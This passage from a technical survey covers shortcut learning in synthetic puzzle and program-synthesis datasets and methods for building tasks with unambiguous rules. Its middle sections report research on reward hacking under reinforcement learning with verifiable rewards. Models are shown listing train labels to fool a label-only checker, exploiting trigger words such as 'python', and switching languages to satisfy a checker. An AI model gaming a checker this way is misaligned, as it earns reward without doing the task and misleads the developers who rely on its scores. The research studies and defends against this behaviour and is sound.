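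A preference for simple functions can also make a network learn a different function from the intended one. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured simplicity by *sensitivity*, the average number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped. They trained transformers on inputs with some bits flipped at random, but kept the labels of the original inputs. For most functions, the transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs but gave wrong answers on clean ones, because the function that best predicts from noisy inputs is often simpler than the one that produced the labels. LSTMs, which have a weaker preference for simple functions, did no better overall.

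Simplicity therefore doesn't reliably predict which rule a network learns, or guarantee that the rule is correct. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys explanations of why large networks generalise well, and concludes that these explanations define simplicity for individual models but don't prove that simpler models generalise better. In a generated puzzle, the correct rule is the one in the generator's code, which may be the more complex of two rules that fit the examples.

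### How people go wrong on the same puzzles

People also tend towards simple rules on ARC puzzles, but often for a different reason. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) analysed wrong answers from a study in which more than 1,700 people attempted the 800 public puzzles in the first version of ARC. For each wrong answer, they gave a language model a program that implemented the correct rule and asked it to change a few lines. They kept the changed program only if it reproduced the person's grid exactly.

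The method produced programs for about half of the wrong answers. On the 400 training puzzles, these were on average 19.1% shorter than the correct programs. The method can shorten a program but never lengthen it, so LeGris and colleagues also ran it on correct answers, where it shortened the programs by only 5.2%. The difference suggests that people who answered incorrectly had usually followed a simpler rule than the intended one.

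Few of these simpler rules were competing rules in the sense used here, since only 1.7% of the reconstructed errors came from programs that reproduced every demonstration. Another 20.9% came from programs that reproduced some of them, and the rest from programs that reproduced none. In one puzzle, the solver must colour the least common shape red and the other shapes blue. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two demonstrations but fails on the third. Of the partly successful programs for the training puzzles, 41% fit the first demonstration or the first few, and 17% fit the last. People may therefore settle on a rule early and not check it against the remaining demonstrations.

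The reconstructed programs suggest that most human mistakes on these puzzles do not come from ambiguity. The people had evidence against their rule and missed it or did not use it, whereas a network trained on ambiguous data has no such evidence. However, the programs describe people's answers, not their thoughts, and the other half of the errors may have different causes.

LeGris and colleagues applied the same method to language models that reason step by step before answering. Less accurate models made errors that simplified the rule more. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at its lowest reasoning effort, which solved 25% of the training puzzles, the programs behind its errors were 29.3% shorter than the comparison programs. For Qwen3.5-27B, which solved 81%, they were 11.9% shorter. Competing rules that fit every demonstration made up 3.0% of GPT-OSS-120B's reconstructed errors and 6.7% of Qwen3.5-27B's.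 As solvers become better at checking their rules, a larger share of their remaining errors may come from puzzles whose demonstrations fit more than one rule.

### What a designer can predict

Clear evidence probably outweighs these preferences. McCoy and colleagues repeated their experiment with training sets that included sentences that distinguished the two rules, some supporting the hierarchical rule and others the linear one. Word-by-word and tree-based networks all learned whichever rule the data supported, with accuracies of 100% in the question task and 91% and 99% in the tense task.

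Without such evidence, a designer can often predict which rules a change will favour. Making a feature easier to extract favours rules that use it, and adding related data that require a certain structure favours rules with that structure. It is much harder to predict how strong the effect will be, because it can depend on details far removed from the task, such as the range of a network's internal values. Most of these findings also come from small networks that learn one rule at a time, and it is uncertain how far they apply to large models that infer a new rule for every puzzle.

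The outcome of a single training run is the hardest thing to predict. If one run in ten ends with the unintended rule, 29 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Zhao, Qin and colleagues could do 80 runs per setting because their networks were small. Training a large model that many times would be too expensive, so its developers usually see only one of the possible outcomes.

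## Shortcuts traced to flawed generators and answer checkers

The training score seldom shows that a network has learned the wrong rule. In several cases, though, researchers have traced a shortcut to a specific flaw in the program that generated the tasks or the one that checked the answers.

### Puzzles that give away their answers

RAVEN, a synthetic dataset from 2019, imitates an intelligence test in which each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing, and the solver picks the missing figure from eight options. The generator made each of the seven wrong options by changing one attribute of the right one, such as its size or colour. The right option therefore had the most common value of every attribute, and a network could find it by comparing the options, without using the grid.

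Researchers confirmed this by hiding the grid. Networks that saw only the options still chose correctly far more often than the 12.5% expected from guessing. In a repaired version, I-RAVEN, right and wrong values of the changed attributes are equally common among the options, and networks that see only the options do little better than guessing.

A reasoning task called LEGO allowed a different shortcut. In *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022) trained networks on shuffled chains of assignments such as a = +1, b = −a, c = +b. The networks had to give the value of every variable, +1 or −1, and were meant to follow the chain from its start. But the generator always made a single unbroken chain, so the last variable is +1 if the total number of minus signs is even and −1 if it is odd. The last variable is also easy to identify because it is the only one that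 appears once; the others appear twice.

Zhang and colleagues noticed the shortcut because transformers trained from random weights on chains of 12 variables learned to predict the last variable correctly before almost all the others, although it needs the most steps. The networks were probably counting minus signs, but the researchers did not locate a counting mechanism inside them. Writing "b = −a" twice in the input, for instance, would defeat the shortcut, because it adds a minus sign without changing any value.

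The shortcut also hurt generalisation. Networks trained on the first five variables and the last one did worse on the variables in between than networks trained on the first five alone. Pretrained networks did not learn the last variable early, and neither did networks first trained to imitate two of a pretrained network's attention patterns. Both remedies changed the network's starting point but did not fix the flawed generator.

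### Random programs with hidden regularities

In program synthesis, a model writes a program that reproduces given input-output examples. In *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019) studied a network that writes programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a walled grid and picks up or puts down markers. The network received five pairs of input and output grids, and its program had to work on those and a sixth pair. After training on an existing collection of randomly generated tasks, it succeeded on 73.5% of the collection's test tasks.

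Shin and colleagues then kept the test programs but replaced the grids with ones in which features such as the number of walls and the number of markers in a cell varied evenly across their range. Accuracy fell to 27.9%. It was lowest, at 0.04%, on grids in which 85% of the cells contained markers, usually eight or nine each. The network had learned to write programs for the kind of grid that the original generator tended to produce.

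To repair the data, they evened out the features. Where a programmer cannot set a feature directly, their method counts how often each value has come up and keeps a new sample with probability

(p_min + ε) / (p(v) + ε),

where p(v) is the frequency of the sample's value, p_min is the frequency of the rarest value, and ε is a small constant that speeds up sampling but makes the result less even. With ε at zero, if a value turns up in 40% of samples and the rarest value in 5%, the method keeps one in eight of the common ones. A network trained on evened-out grids scored 69% on the grids where the original had scored 0.04%.

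The programs also had a hidden regularity. Every program in the original data contained at least two actions, at least one of which was `move`. The network scored 99.2% on the original test programs that had only actions and no loops or conditions, but 16% on new programs consisting of a single action, which should be the easiest of all. Adding 20,000 action-only programs of each length from 1 to 20 mostly failed to repair this weakness, raising the single-action score to only 20%.

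In a simpler task, a network had to give the last digit of an arithmetic expression's result. Evening out the distribution of one feature at a time, such as the expression's length, raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points for one common sampling method and 5.0 points for another.

The gains were less clear on 36 Karel problems that people had written for teaching. The original network solved 4, and the one trained on evened-out grids solved 7. When Shin and colleagues also varied the number of examples shown during training, the counts rose to 12 and 11. The teaching problems often came with a single example, so always training with five had hurt performance more than the skewed grids had.

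Suh and Timen (2020) found in *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis* that evening out the distribution of features was often not enough in DeepCoder, a small language for manipulating lists of integers. The programmer must think of the right features in advance, just as they must think of competing rules in grid tasks. Many inputs are also invalid for many DeepCoder programs, and the method made the chosen features only slightly more even. Suh and Timen instead searched automatically for ranges of inputs on which the current model failed and added tasks from those ranges to the training data. The resulting model did better than the others on two test sets designed to resemble examples that people write.

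They also considered whether ambiguous examples caused the failures. Their scorer accepted any program that reproduced the examples, so ambiguity made a task easier to solve and could not explain a low score. This argument is weaker for Karel, where a program also had to work on the sixth grid. A program that followed a competing rule could fit the five visible pairs and fail on the sixth.

### Right sums from wrong digits

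Some systems combine a neural network with a fixed program. In one task for these systems, the network reads two handwritten digits and the program adds them. The network learns only from the sums, without labels for the individual digits.

Suppose a network that reads digits is trained on the pairs 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2. If it reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0 and 2 as 1, it computes 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2, getting both sums right while misreading every digit. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues call this a *reasoning shortcut* in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) and show how to count the wrong readings that fit a given set of training pairs.

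Marconato and colleagues tested three systems on a version of the task with only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, half with two even digits and half with two odd digits. One system scored 99.3 out of 100 for its sums and 0.2 for its digits. The other two also scored close to zero for their digits. A developer who checked only the sums would not have noticed the problem. The researchers could measure it only because they knew the true digits.

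One repair was to make the network predict the product of the digits as well as their sum. In the example above, the wrong reading turns 0 × 2 into 1 × 1, which changes the product from 0 to 1, so the network can no longer use it. In a similar experiment, digit scores were about 0 when the systems learned only sums, and between 98 and 100 when they learned both.

Even when training showed all 100 pairs, 83% to 100% of the well-trained runs still learned wrong digits if the network read both images at once. None did when the same network read each image separately. Reading the images separately was not enough for the task with 16 pairs, where Marconato and colleagues also tried supplying the correct reading of some digits and adding further training penalties. Combinations of these brought two systems to digit scores above 96, but the third system never exceeded 62.

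### Rewarding whatever the checker accepts

In all these cases, the training data contained one correct output for each task. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a common way to train language models to reason, the model instead writes several answers to a task, a *checker* scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The checker may be another language model, a set of tests for computer code, or a program that compares the final answer with a reference.

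A widely used version of this method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group. The answer with reward rᵢ receives the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. If the checker accepts two of eight answers, each accepted answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. An answer that the checker accepts by mistake gets the same +1.73 as a correct one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, who reviewed 58 studies of checker errors, point out that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the checker accepts.

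### Listing the trains

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied this problem in a task that asks for a rule. The model reads a description of several trains, which includes details such as the colours of their cars and whether each train goes east or west. It must write the shortest logical rule that separates the two groups and captures the pattern in the trains' attributes. A correct answer might be, "A train goes east if it has a red car."

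The usual checker runs the rule on the trains in the task and accepts it if the rule labels every eastbound train, and no westbound train, as eastbound. Helff and colleagues call this *extensional* checking because it uses only the labels that the rule assigns. Logicians often check rules this way because the same rule can be written in many equivalent ways, so comparing its text with a reference rule is unreliable.

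Some models answered by listing each train's direction: train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on. The checker accepts the list because every label is right, although the list can't classify a new train. Other answers looked more like a rule but still covered only the given trains, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1", where the names belong to individual cars.

In the terms used for grid puzzles, the list is a competing rule. Like the absurd rule that blackens a single unseen grid, it is allowed only if nothing limits the class of rules. The instructions limit that class to patterns in the attributes, but the checker doesn't enforce the limit. The train task also lacks the query about a new case that would expose a list in an ARC task.

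### Renaming the objects

To detect lists, Helff and colleagues developed *isomorphic perturbation testing*. It checks one answer twice:

1. The first check runs the model's rule on the original task.
2. A program then gives every train and car a new name. The attributes, the labels, and the record of which car belongs to which train stay the same.
3. The second check runs the same rule, unchanged, on the renamed task.

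A rule about red cars passes both checks, because the same trains still have red cars. A list of train names passes the first check but fails the second, because no train is called "train 0" anymore. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes only the first check. The test needs only the model's answer, so it works on closed models whose weights and reasoning are hidden.

This is similar to recolouring a grid puzzle so that a network cannot rely on stored colours. But here the renaming happens after the model answers, so the model cannot copy the new names into its list.

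The test catches only answers that depend on names, so an answer that uses attributes can pass without being the intended rule. If the eastbound trains are the only ones with a red car and also the only ones with a short car, a rule about either feature passes both checks, whichever feature the generator used. A long answer that lists every attribute of each eastbound train also passes, as long as no westbound train matches one of the descriptions.

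### How often models listed the trains

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks, 250 at each of four difficulty levels, and collected one answer per task. The table shows the number of shortcuts at each level. The last two columns give the share of each model's answers to hard tasks that passed both checks, and the share that the label-only checker would have accepted.

| Model and reasoning effort | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard tasks solved | Hard tasks accepted on labels alone |
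|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% | 77% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% | 5% |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% | 2% |

GPT-5 nano ranks first on hard tasks under the label-only checker, ahead of the much larger GPT-5, but it solves almost none of them under the stricter check.

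Shortcuts were far more common on harder tasks. The two harder levels account for 459 of the 500 shortcuts in the table, although GPT-5 nano alone produced 368. GPT-5 mini shows the same pattern with fewer shortcuts. Its shortcuts also increased with reasoning effort, from none at low effort to 32 at medium and 83 at high. Helff and colleagues suggest that the model uses some of the extra computation to find ways around the checker. But the extra effort also produced more real solutions. Between medium and high effort, the model solved about 52 more hard tasks, a rise of 21 percentage points, and took 41 more shortcuts on hard tasks.

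Eight models that had not gone through RLVR, including GPT-4o and three sizes of Ministral, produced no shortcuts. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR-trained models. The comparison supports a link, but two Olmo-3 models trained with RLVR also produced no shortcuts. The researchers also had to presume which training methods OpenAI used for its models, and they could not know whether it had ever used a checker like this one. The Olmo models offer a closer comparison, because Olmo-3.1 used the same setup as Olmo-3 with longer RLVR training. The number of shortcuts rose from 0 for Olmo-3 to 13 for Olmo-3.1.

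### Training with two checkers

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence of cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model on the train tasks for about 500 steps. One copy got its reward from the label-only checker and the other from the checker that renames the objects. Everything else was the same, and they recorded both scores throughout.

With the label-only checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The label-only score then kept rising while the stricter score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming checker, the scores stayed together for the whole run, so this change removed the shortcut.

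A simple calculation suggests why lists appear mainly on hard tasks. Suppose the model answers with a list in a share p of its attempts and looks for a real rule in the rest, and that its real rules are correct with probability s. The label-only checker always accepts a complete list. In the plainest form of reinforcement learning, training then pushes the model towards lists with a strength proportional to

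p(1 − p)(1 − s).

The push nearly vanishes on an easy task, where s is close to 1, because an honest attempt earns almost as much reward as a list. When s is 0.03, the push is almost as strong as it can be. Because of the factor p, the model must sometimes produce a list by chance before training can reinforce it, so the use of lists grows slowly at first and then accelerates. This would fit a gap that opens halfway through a run. If the checker renames the objects, a list earns no reward and the push becomes −p(1 − p)s, which is never positive.

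The experiment compares only one run per checker, so the random seed may have influenced the result. All the tasks come from one benchmark about trains, and larger models may behave differently. Helff and colleagues call the lists disguised as rules especially concerning, because training may encourage models to hide what they are doing. But they saw only the closed models' final answers, which aren't enough to show that a model was hiding anything. It may simply have written a list in the format that the task required.

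### Leaky tests with little effect

Models do not always exploit a faulty checker. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) examined MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises that developers use to train models. Each exercise comes with about three tests. If all three tests of a function that finds the largest number in a list use positive numbers, for example, a program that starts with zero as the largest value so far will pass, even though it fails on a list of negative numbers. The tests lack an example that distinguishes a correct program from this wrong one, just as a grid task can lack an example that distinguishes the intended rule from another.

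Zhang registered the main hypotheses and analyses before seeing the results. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 exercises for 400 steps, using the original tests to determine its reward. A second copy was trained the same way, but its reward came from a larger set of about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Zhang repeated both runs with five random seeds and evaluated all the models on other exercises, using the larger kind of test set.

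The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. But the model trained with the larger test sets scored only 0.2 points higher on the held-out exercises (90% confidence interval −0.4 to 0.7), and both models had improved over their starting point. The model trained with the original tests did not learn to exploit their weaknesses more as training went on. Of its rewarded answers, 14.5% failed the larger test set in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last.

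Zhang reviewed all 2,821 of those answers and judged about 48% to be faulty programs. The rest had failed for other reasons, such as errors in the larger test set, inputs that the exercise did not allow, or a mismatch over a convention. The larger test set was therefore also flawed, and counting all 2,821 answers as model errors would have roughly doubled the error count.

Training mostly rewarded mistakes that the models already made, without teaching them to make more. Zhang sampled the untrained models on 11 persistent problem cases and kept only the answers that the weak tests accepted. In 9 of the cases, the typical wrong output was already as common as it was after training. In the largest of these, all 55 faulty programs were different, so the model had not settled on a trick.

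Two other small models showed the same general pattern of rewarded errors. The errors did not become more common in fresh 800-step runs of these models, although for one of them the test could not rule out a rise of about four points. The main experiment can't reliably detect a true loss between 0.2 and 1.5 points on held-out exercises. All the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the result does not show that leaky tests are safe for larger models or longer programs.

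### When a faulty checker becomes a target

The two experiments differ in how widely a model can reuse a mistake that the checker accepts. Listing the trains works on every task and requires only their names and labels. A weak set of Python tests accepts different wrong programs for each exercise. To exploit it deliberately, a model would need to know which tests are missing, which the exercise doesn't reveal. A wrong program that passes the tests also earns the same reward as a correct one, so training doesn't favor the mistake when the model can produce both.

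Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such differences by adding errors to a checker for arithmetic problems. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6% when the checker had no errors. Accuracy ended at 0.6% when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and levelled off at 64.3% when it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly". A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause such a loss, because it offered too little advantage over solving the problem. The loss grew with how often the model used the trigger at the start and how much the trigger then improved its reward. The same two quantities appear in the calculation for the lists.

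Egashira and colleagues conclude that a checker's overall error rate does not predict which outcome will follow. Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion in their review. In the studies they covered, random errors mostly slowed learning, while errors that a model could learn to trigger led to stagnation or collapse. Most of those studies used Qwen models and mathematical tasks, so the pattern may not hold for other models or tasks.

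### Absorbing a convention and exploiting a checker

A model that absorbs a convention answers correctly in training and fails only when a task follows a different convention, whereas a model that exploits a checker is rewarded for wrong answers during training. In the train task, a list of trains is wrong under any generator's convention because the task requires a pattern.

A convention therefore fills a gap in the demonstrations, whereas an exploited checker gives some wrong answers the same reward as correct ones, even though the task is clear. The digit-addition task has features of both. Its sums are correct but the digits behind them are wrong, and the training loss does not depend directly on the digits.

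In supervised training, the generator supplies the conventional answer every time, so the model doesn't have to discover it. A model trained with reinforcement learning must first produce the faulty answer itself, so it may never learn a rare or difficult exploit.

A checker that rejects correct answers in an unexpected form can also teach the model to use the form the checker accepts. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker rejected correct answers in English, and the model began to answer in Chinese. Its answers were still correct, but the task did not call for Chinese.

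In both failures, the training signal does not distinguish the intended behaviour from an alternative, so the problem does not show up in the training curve. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a version of this for checkers. The observations available during RLVR are in general not enough to detect wrong answers that the checker accepts, or to guarantee that a correction will reduce them without also losing correct ones. Their remedy is to audit whether some of the answers are correct, which adds information from outside the reward.

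An audit of this kind can take little compute. Zhang drew 16 answers per exercise from the untrained model and compared the verdicts of the two test sets. The exercises where the verdicts differed most were largely those where training later rewarded faulty answers (rank correlation 0.80). But re-marking existing answers cannot expose an absorbed convention, because those answers are correct. To find one, a developer needs new tasks whose demonstrations show a different convention.

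## Building tasks whose examples settle the rule

The ambiguity that lets a network absorb a convention is in the tasks before training starts, so task builders can remove it. Cole and Osman recommend over-specification, or surplus evidence for the intended rule, but describe no procedure for it. Later generators make the steps explicit, and the most thorough check each task against a list of competing rules.

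### Refuting the competing rules

Over-specification takes four steps:

1. List the plausible rules that a solver might confuse with the intended one.
2. Choose demonstrations on which each of these competing rules gives a wrong output, preferably more than once.
3. Run simple shortcuts, such as copying the input, and discard the task if one of them solves it.
4. Replay every label, which means running the rule's program again on each stored input and comparing the result with the stored output.

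In the puzzle where blue lines turn red rectangles blue, the intended rule might be that a line recolours only the rectangles it crosses. A programmer might list four competing rules: a line also recolours rectangles it only touches, every rectangle turns blue, only the largest rectangle turns blue, and only horizontal lines have an effect. The table shows four demonstrations and which of the competing rules each one refutes.

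| Demonstration | Touching counts | Every rectangle | Largest only | Horizontal lines only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A horizontal line crosses a small rectangle, and a larger one stands apart | | refuted | refuted | |
| A vertical line crosses a small rectangle and touches a larger one | refuted | refuted | refuted | refuted |
| A horizontal line touches the only rectangle | refuted | refuted | refuted | |
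| A vertical line crosses the only rectangle | | | | refuted |

Each competing rule fails at least twice, so the remaining demonstrations still refute all four if a solver misreads any one of them.

The query needs the same care as the demonstrations. If lines cross all its rectangles, a solver can get the right answer by replacing red with blue everywhere. If they cross none, it can copy the input. Neither shortcut works on a query with one crossed and one touched rectangle. Such a query also lets training penalize a network that follows the touching rule when the demonstrations contradict it. If the loss covers only the query's answer, that network incurs no penalty on a query without a touched rectangle, however clear the demonstrations are.

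Rerunning the program on the inputs catches stored outputs that it no longer reproduces, for instance because someone changed its definition of "touching" after generating half the data.

These steps settle the rule within a task. The generator must still apply the touching rule in some other tasks. Otherwise, a network can memorize the crossing rule and ignore the demonstrations.

### The fewest examples that are enough

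In learning theory, a *teaching set* for a rule is a set of examples that fits this rule and no other rule in a given class. Let Δ(h, g) be the inputs on which the intended rule h and another rule g give different outputs. A set of examples T is a teaching set for h in the class H if

T ∩ Δ(h, g) ≠ ∅ for every other rule g in H.

In other words, T must contain at least one discriminating example for each competitor. The *teaching dimension* of h is the size of its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of the class is the largest teaching dimension of any rule in it.

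In the example above, the teaching dimension of the crossing rule is one, because the second demonstration rules out all four competitors. Rules with a threshold are also easy to teach. To show that rectangles turn blue if they are at least five cells wide, a teacher needs only a rectangle four cells wide that stays red and one five cells wide that turns blue, no matter how many other thresholds are possible. The rule that copies every grid is much harder to teach when its competitors are the absurd rules that copy every grid except one, which they turn black. The teacher has to show every grid, because each omitted grid fails to rule out one absurd rule.

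Choosing examples deliberately takes far fewer than drawing them at random. The earlier case with 20 competitors took 73 random examples, but a programmer who picks one to rule out each competitor needs at most 20, and fewer if some examples rule out several. Finding the smallest set is computationally hard when the list of competitors is long, but the programmer can get a fairly small one by repeatedly adding the example that rules out the most remaining competitors.

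It helps to include more demonstrations than the minimum, because a teaching set is only guaranteed to identify the correct rule among the candidates it was built to distinguish. If the small rectangle in the second demonstration happens to be on the left, that grid also fits the rule "the leftmost rectangle turns blue", which was not on the list. Additional, varied demonstrations may rule out alternatives that nobody thought of.

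Test-time training is another reason to include at least two demonstrations that refute the touching rule. If only one does, the remaining demonstrations contain no evidence against the rule when that one becomes the practice query, and the network practises on an underspecified task.

Solvers also overlook evidence, as people did in the study by LeGris and colleagues, but a minimal teaching set relies on the solver considering exactly the listed rules and eliminating them without a mistake.

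If a solver can handle hundreds of examples, using many of them can partly replace choosing them carefully. In the 2025 Google Code Golf Championship, contestants tried to write the shortest Python program that solves each of the 400 original ARC training puzzles. To keep contestants from storing the few published outputs in their programs, the organisers used *ARC-GEN* to produce 100,000 test pairs, an average of 250 per puzzle. A program that is wrong on 1% of grids would still pass 250 random ones about 8% of the time.

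### Conditions on a whole task

An ARC-style task has room for only a few demonstrations, so the generator has to choose them as a set. In ARC-TGI, which Lehmann and colleagues released in March 2026, the function `create_grids` selects the demonstrations. Separate functions create the inputs and apply the rule, so programmers can vary the grids widely and still control what the demonstrations show together.

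Lehmann and colleagues describe three ways independently drawn pairs can fail. The demonstrations may lack a variation the rule depends on, the query may contain a feature that no demonstration explains, or a trivial rule such as copying the input may happen to fit.

One of their puzzles has different rules for 3-by-3 and 5-by-5 objects. Its `create_grids` function requires at least one demonstration with each size, because a query with a size the demonstrations lacked would be unsolvable. It also gives the query a different number of objects than the demonstrations have, as the original puzzle does, so a rule tied to that number would not help.

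*Rejection sampling* redraws any set that breaks a condition, and it takes more draws when the required feature is rarer. If 10% of random grids contain a touched rectangle, 41% of five-demonstration sets contain at least one, so the function needs 2.4 attempts on average. If the programmer requires touched rectangles in two different demonstrations, it needs about 12. Placing the touched rectangles deliberately avoids the wasted draws.

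Programmers also decide which features stay fixed within a task. In the original version of the puzzle that stacks line segments, the segments always gather at the bottom and line up on the right. The ARC-TGI generator makes both choices *task variables*, which it draws once per task, so its tasks cover all four combinations of top or bottom with left or right.

ARC-TGI exports each task with a program that has the sampled values filled in and must reproduce every stored output. Other automatic checks look for malformed grids and, in tasks where this is not allowed, for colours that appear only in the query. An optional screen finds tasks in which all outputs are identical or every output copies its input, and ARC-TGI keeps these only if that is the intended rule.

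The authors did the rest of the checking themselves. Over 14 months, they repeatedly drew tasks from each generator, looked at them, and fixed rules that broke in unusual cases. Language models helped write the code, but their code worked at the first attempt for only 40% of the generators. Further prompting raised this to 65%, and people wrote part of the code for the other 35%.

None of these checks looks for a competing rule. The conditions remove only the ambiguities that a generator's author foresaw, and Lehmann and colleagues leave automatically detecting multiple consistent rules to future work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved tasks from 190 of the 200 generators they tested it on, so most generators produce at least some solvable tasks. But a solver can also answer an ambiguous task correctly by guessing which of the consistent rules the generator uses.

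### Searching for competing rules automatically

A program can search for competing rules only if it can list them. In the corpus that Nguyen and Trinh published in November 2026, every rule is a short program in a small language made for grids. One rule takes the three topmost objects, aligns their upper-right corners, and keeps the cells that all three cover. Since each rule combines standard parts of the language, a computer can produce similar rules by changing one part, for example by aligning a different corner.

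Nguyen and Trinh first had to remove duplicates, because differently written programs can compute the same function. No example can distinguish two such programs, so a check that requires an example to rule out the other program would reject every task. Duplicates would also make some rules more common in the training data, and a network could learn to prefer them.

They compared the programs by their behaviour rather than their code. They ran each candidate on a fixed set of test inputs, usually 220 grids, and recorded its outputs and errors as its *behavioural signature*. To enter the corpus, a candidate had to run successfully on at least 16 inputs and differ from every admitted rule in at least three places in the signature. It still had to differ by this much after allowing for rotations and reflections, so that "move the object up" and "move the object left" would not both count as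 new. The table shows what happened to the 89,600 candidates.

| Result | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 37,102 | 41.4% |
| Same behaviour as another rule after rotation or reflection | 29,423 | 32.8% |
| Fewer than 16 successful runs | 16,957 | 18.9% |
| Same behaviour as another rule | 5,705 | 6.4% |
| Fewer than three differences from another rule | 413 | 0.5% |

Although no two candidates had the same program structure, 39% of them duplicated another rule's behaviour, so checking only the code would have missed all of these duplicates.

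Requiring three differences also tends to exclude pairs of rules that rarely disagree. If the 220 grids are treated as random, two rules that differ on 1% of inputs have a 62% chance of showing fewer than three differences, and then only one of them can be included. The remaining rules are easier to tell apart with a few demonstrations.

### Testing each task against its nearest rivals

Each task in the corpus has five demonstrations and one query with a known answer, which makes six pairs. The generator proposes grids for a rule and accepts the task only if it passes four tests:

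- Running the rule again reproduces all six outputs exactly.
- Every step of the rule changes the output on at least two pairs. A step that never matters would leave a shorter rule standing.
- Every competing rule on the task's list is wrong on at least two pairs. The list contains up to eight admitted rules with similar signatures, and every variant of the program that differs from it in one part.
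- None of 12 shortcut solvers finds the query's output from the five demonstrations.

A competing rule must fail on two of the six pairs, so whichever pair serves as the query, at least one of the other five still refutes that rule. This suits test-time training, which holds out demonstrations as queries in the same way.

The shortcut solvers try simple tricks such as copying the input, giving the same output every time, swapping two colours, cutting out a fixed part of the grid, or repeating the output of a demonstration. Nguyen and Trinh also ran them on tasks from one of their earlier generators, which had no such test, and the solvers got 15.7% right. A network trained on that data could have solved about one task in six without learning any of the intended rules.

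The generator produced an acceptable task for 13,166 (71%) of the 18,635 admitted rules it tried. The share was 100% for rules that combine two framed panels, but 46% for a family of longer programs that select an object, transform it in several steps, and draw the result. Longer programs may fail more often because they have more steps that must matter and more variants to refute.

Nguyen and Trinh kept 10,000 of these rules and added 2,000 from an earlier version of the corpus. The older rules had passed a stricter test, in which the six pairs had to rule out every other program in a pool of 2,500. They then generated up to seven more tasks per rule, bringing the total to 95,993. Building the 12,000 rules took about 56 hours on 14 processor cores or similar workers, without graphics cards, and no language model wrote or labelled any of the rules.

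### A guarantee against a finite list

The four tests guarantee only that the six pairs refute the listed competitors, which come from the same language as the rules. If that language can express crossing but not touching, the touching rule never appears on any list, and a task can pass every test even though its pairs fit both rules. Adding operations to the language lengthens the list, but a solver may still think of a rule that the language cannot express.

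The search can also miss close competitors within the language, because the generator saves time by using an approximate comparison of signatures to find similar rules. A separate audit repeated every test on the 10,000 newer rules, but not on the additional tasks generated later. Nguyen and Trinh did not test whether people or models can work out the rules from the demonstrations, and training on the corpus did not improve their models' scores on real ARC tasks.

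Rejecting tasks solvable by shortcuts can remove legitimate rules. In some real ARC puzzles, the rule is to crop the input. Among outputs smaller than their inputs, 23.7% are crops of the input in the ARC-AGI-2 training set, compared with 0.1% in the corpus, because tasks solvable by cropping were rejected. ARC-TGI avoids this problem by letting authors keep a trivial rule when they intend it.

Even when a corpus settles each task's rule, its tasks can still share conventions. In this corpus, every input has six colours and a ten-cell key along its border, which assigns each colour a role such as object or background. The assignment changes with every pair, so a network cannot memorise each colour's role, but the key always has the same form. Because keys take a new form in every ARC-AGI-2 task, Nguyen and Trinh warn that a model can learn such regularities as shortcuts.

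### Checking tasks by hand

*ConceptARC-100* relies more on people. It contains 1,600 tasks from the generator in *ConceptARC at Scale*, 100 for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "count". The generator keeps a combination of layout, selection and action only if it expresses the intended concept and produces valid, non-trivial examples in a trial run. For many tasks, it also requires the demonstrations to vary in properties such as the shape, direction or number of objects.

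Each task has three demonstrations and ten queries, and having that many queries makes a gap in the demonstrations much more likely to affect an answer. Suppose again that 10% of random grids contain a touched rectangle. In 73% of tasks, none of the three random demonstrations contains one, so they don't show how the rule treats touching. With one query per task, about 7% of tasks would have a query that depends on this missing information. With ten, 47% have at least one such query. A generator that draws many queries per task therefore needs stricter conditions on the demonstrations.

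The researchers looked for duplicates across concepts by running each task's program on the other task's grids. They treated two tasks as the same if both programs reproduced all the outputs. This test can wrongly match two different rules when the available grids don't distinguish them, but it cannot miss a true duplicate. They found five matching pairs and replaced them.

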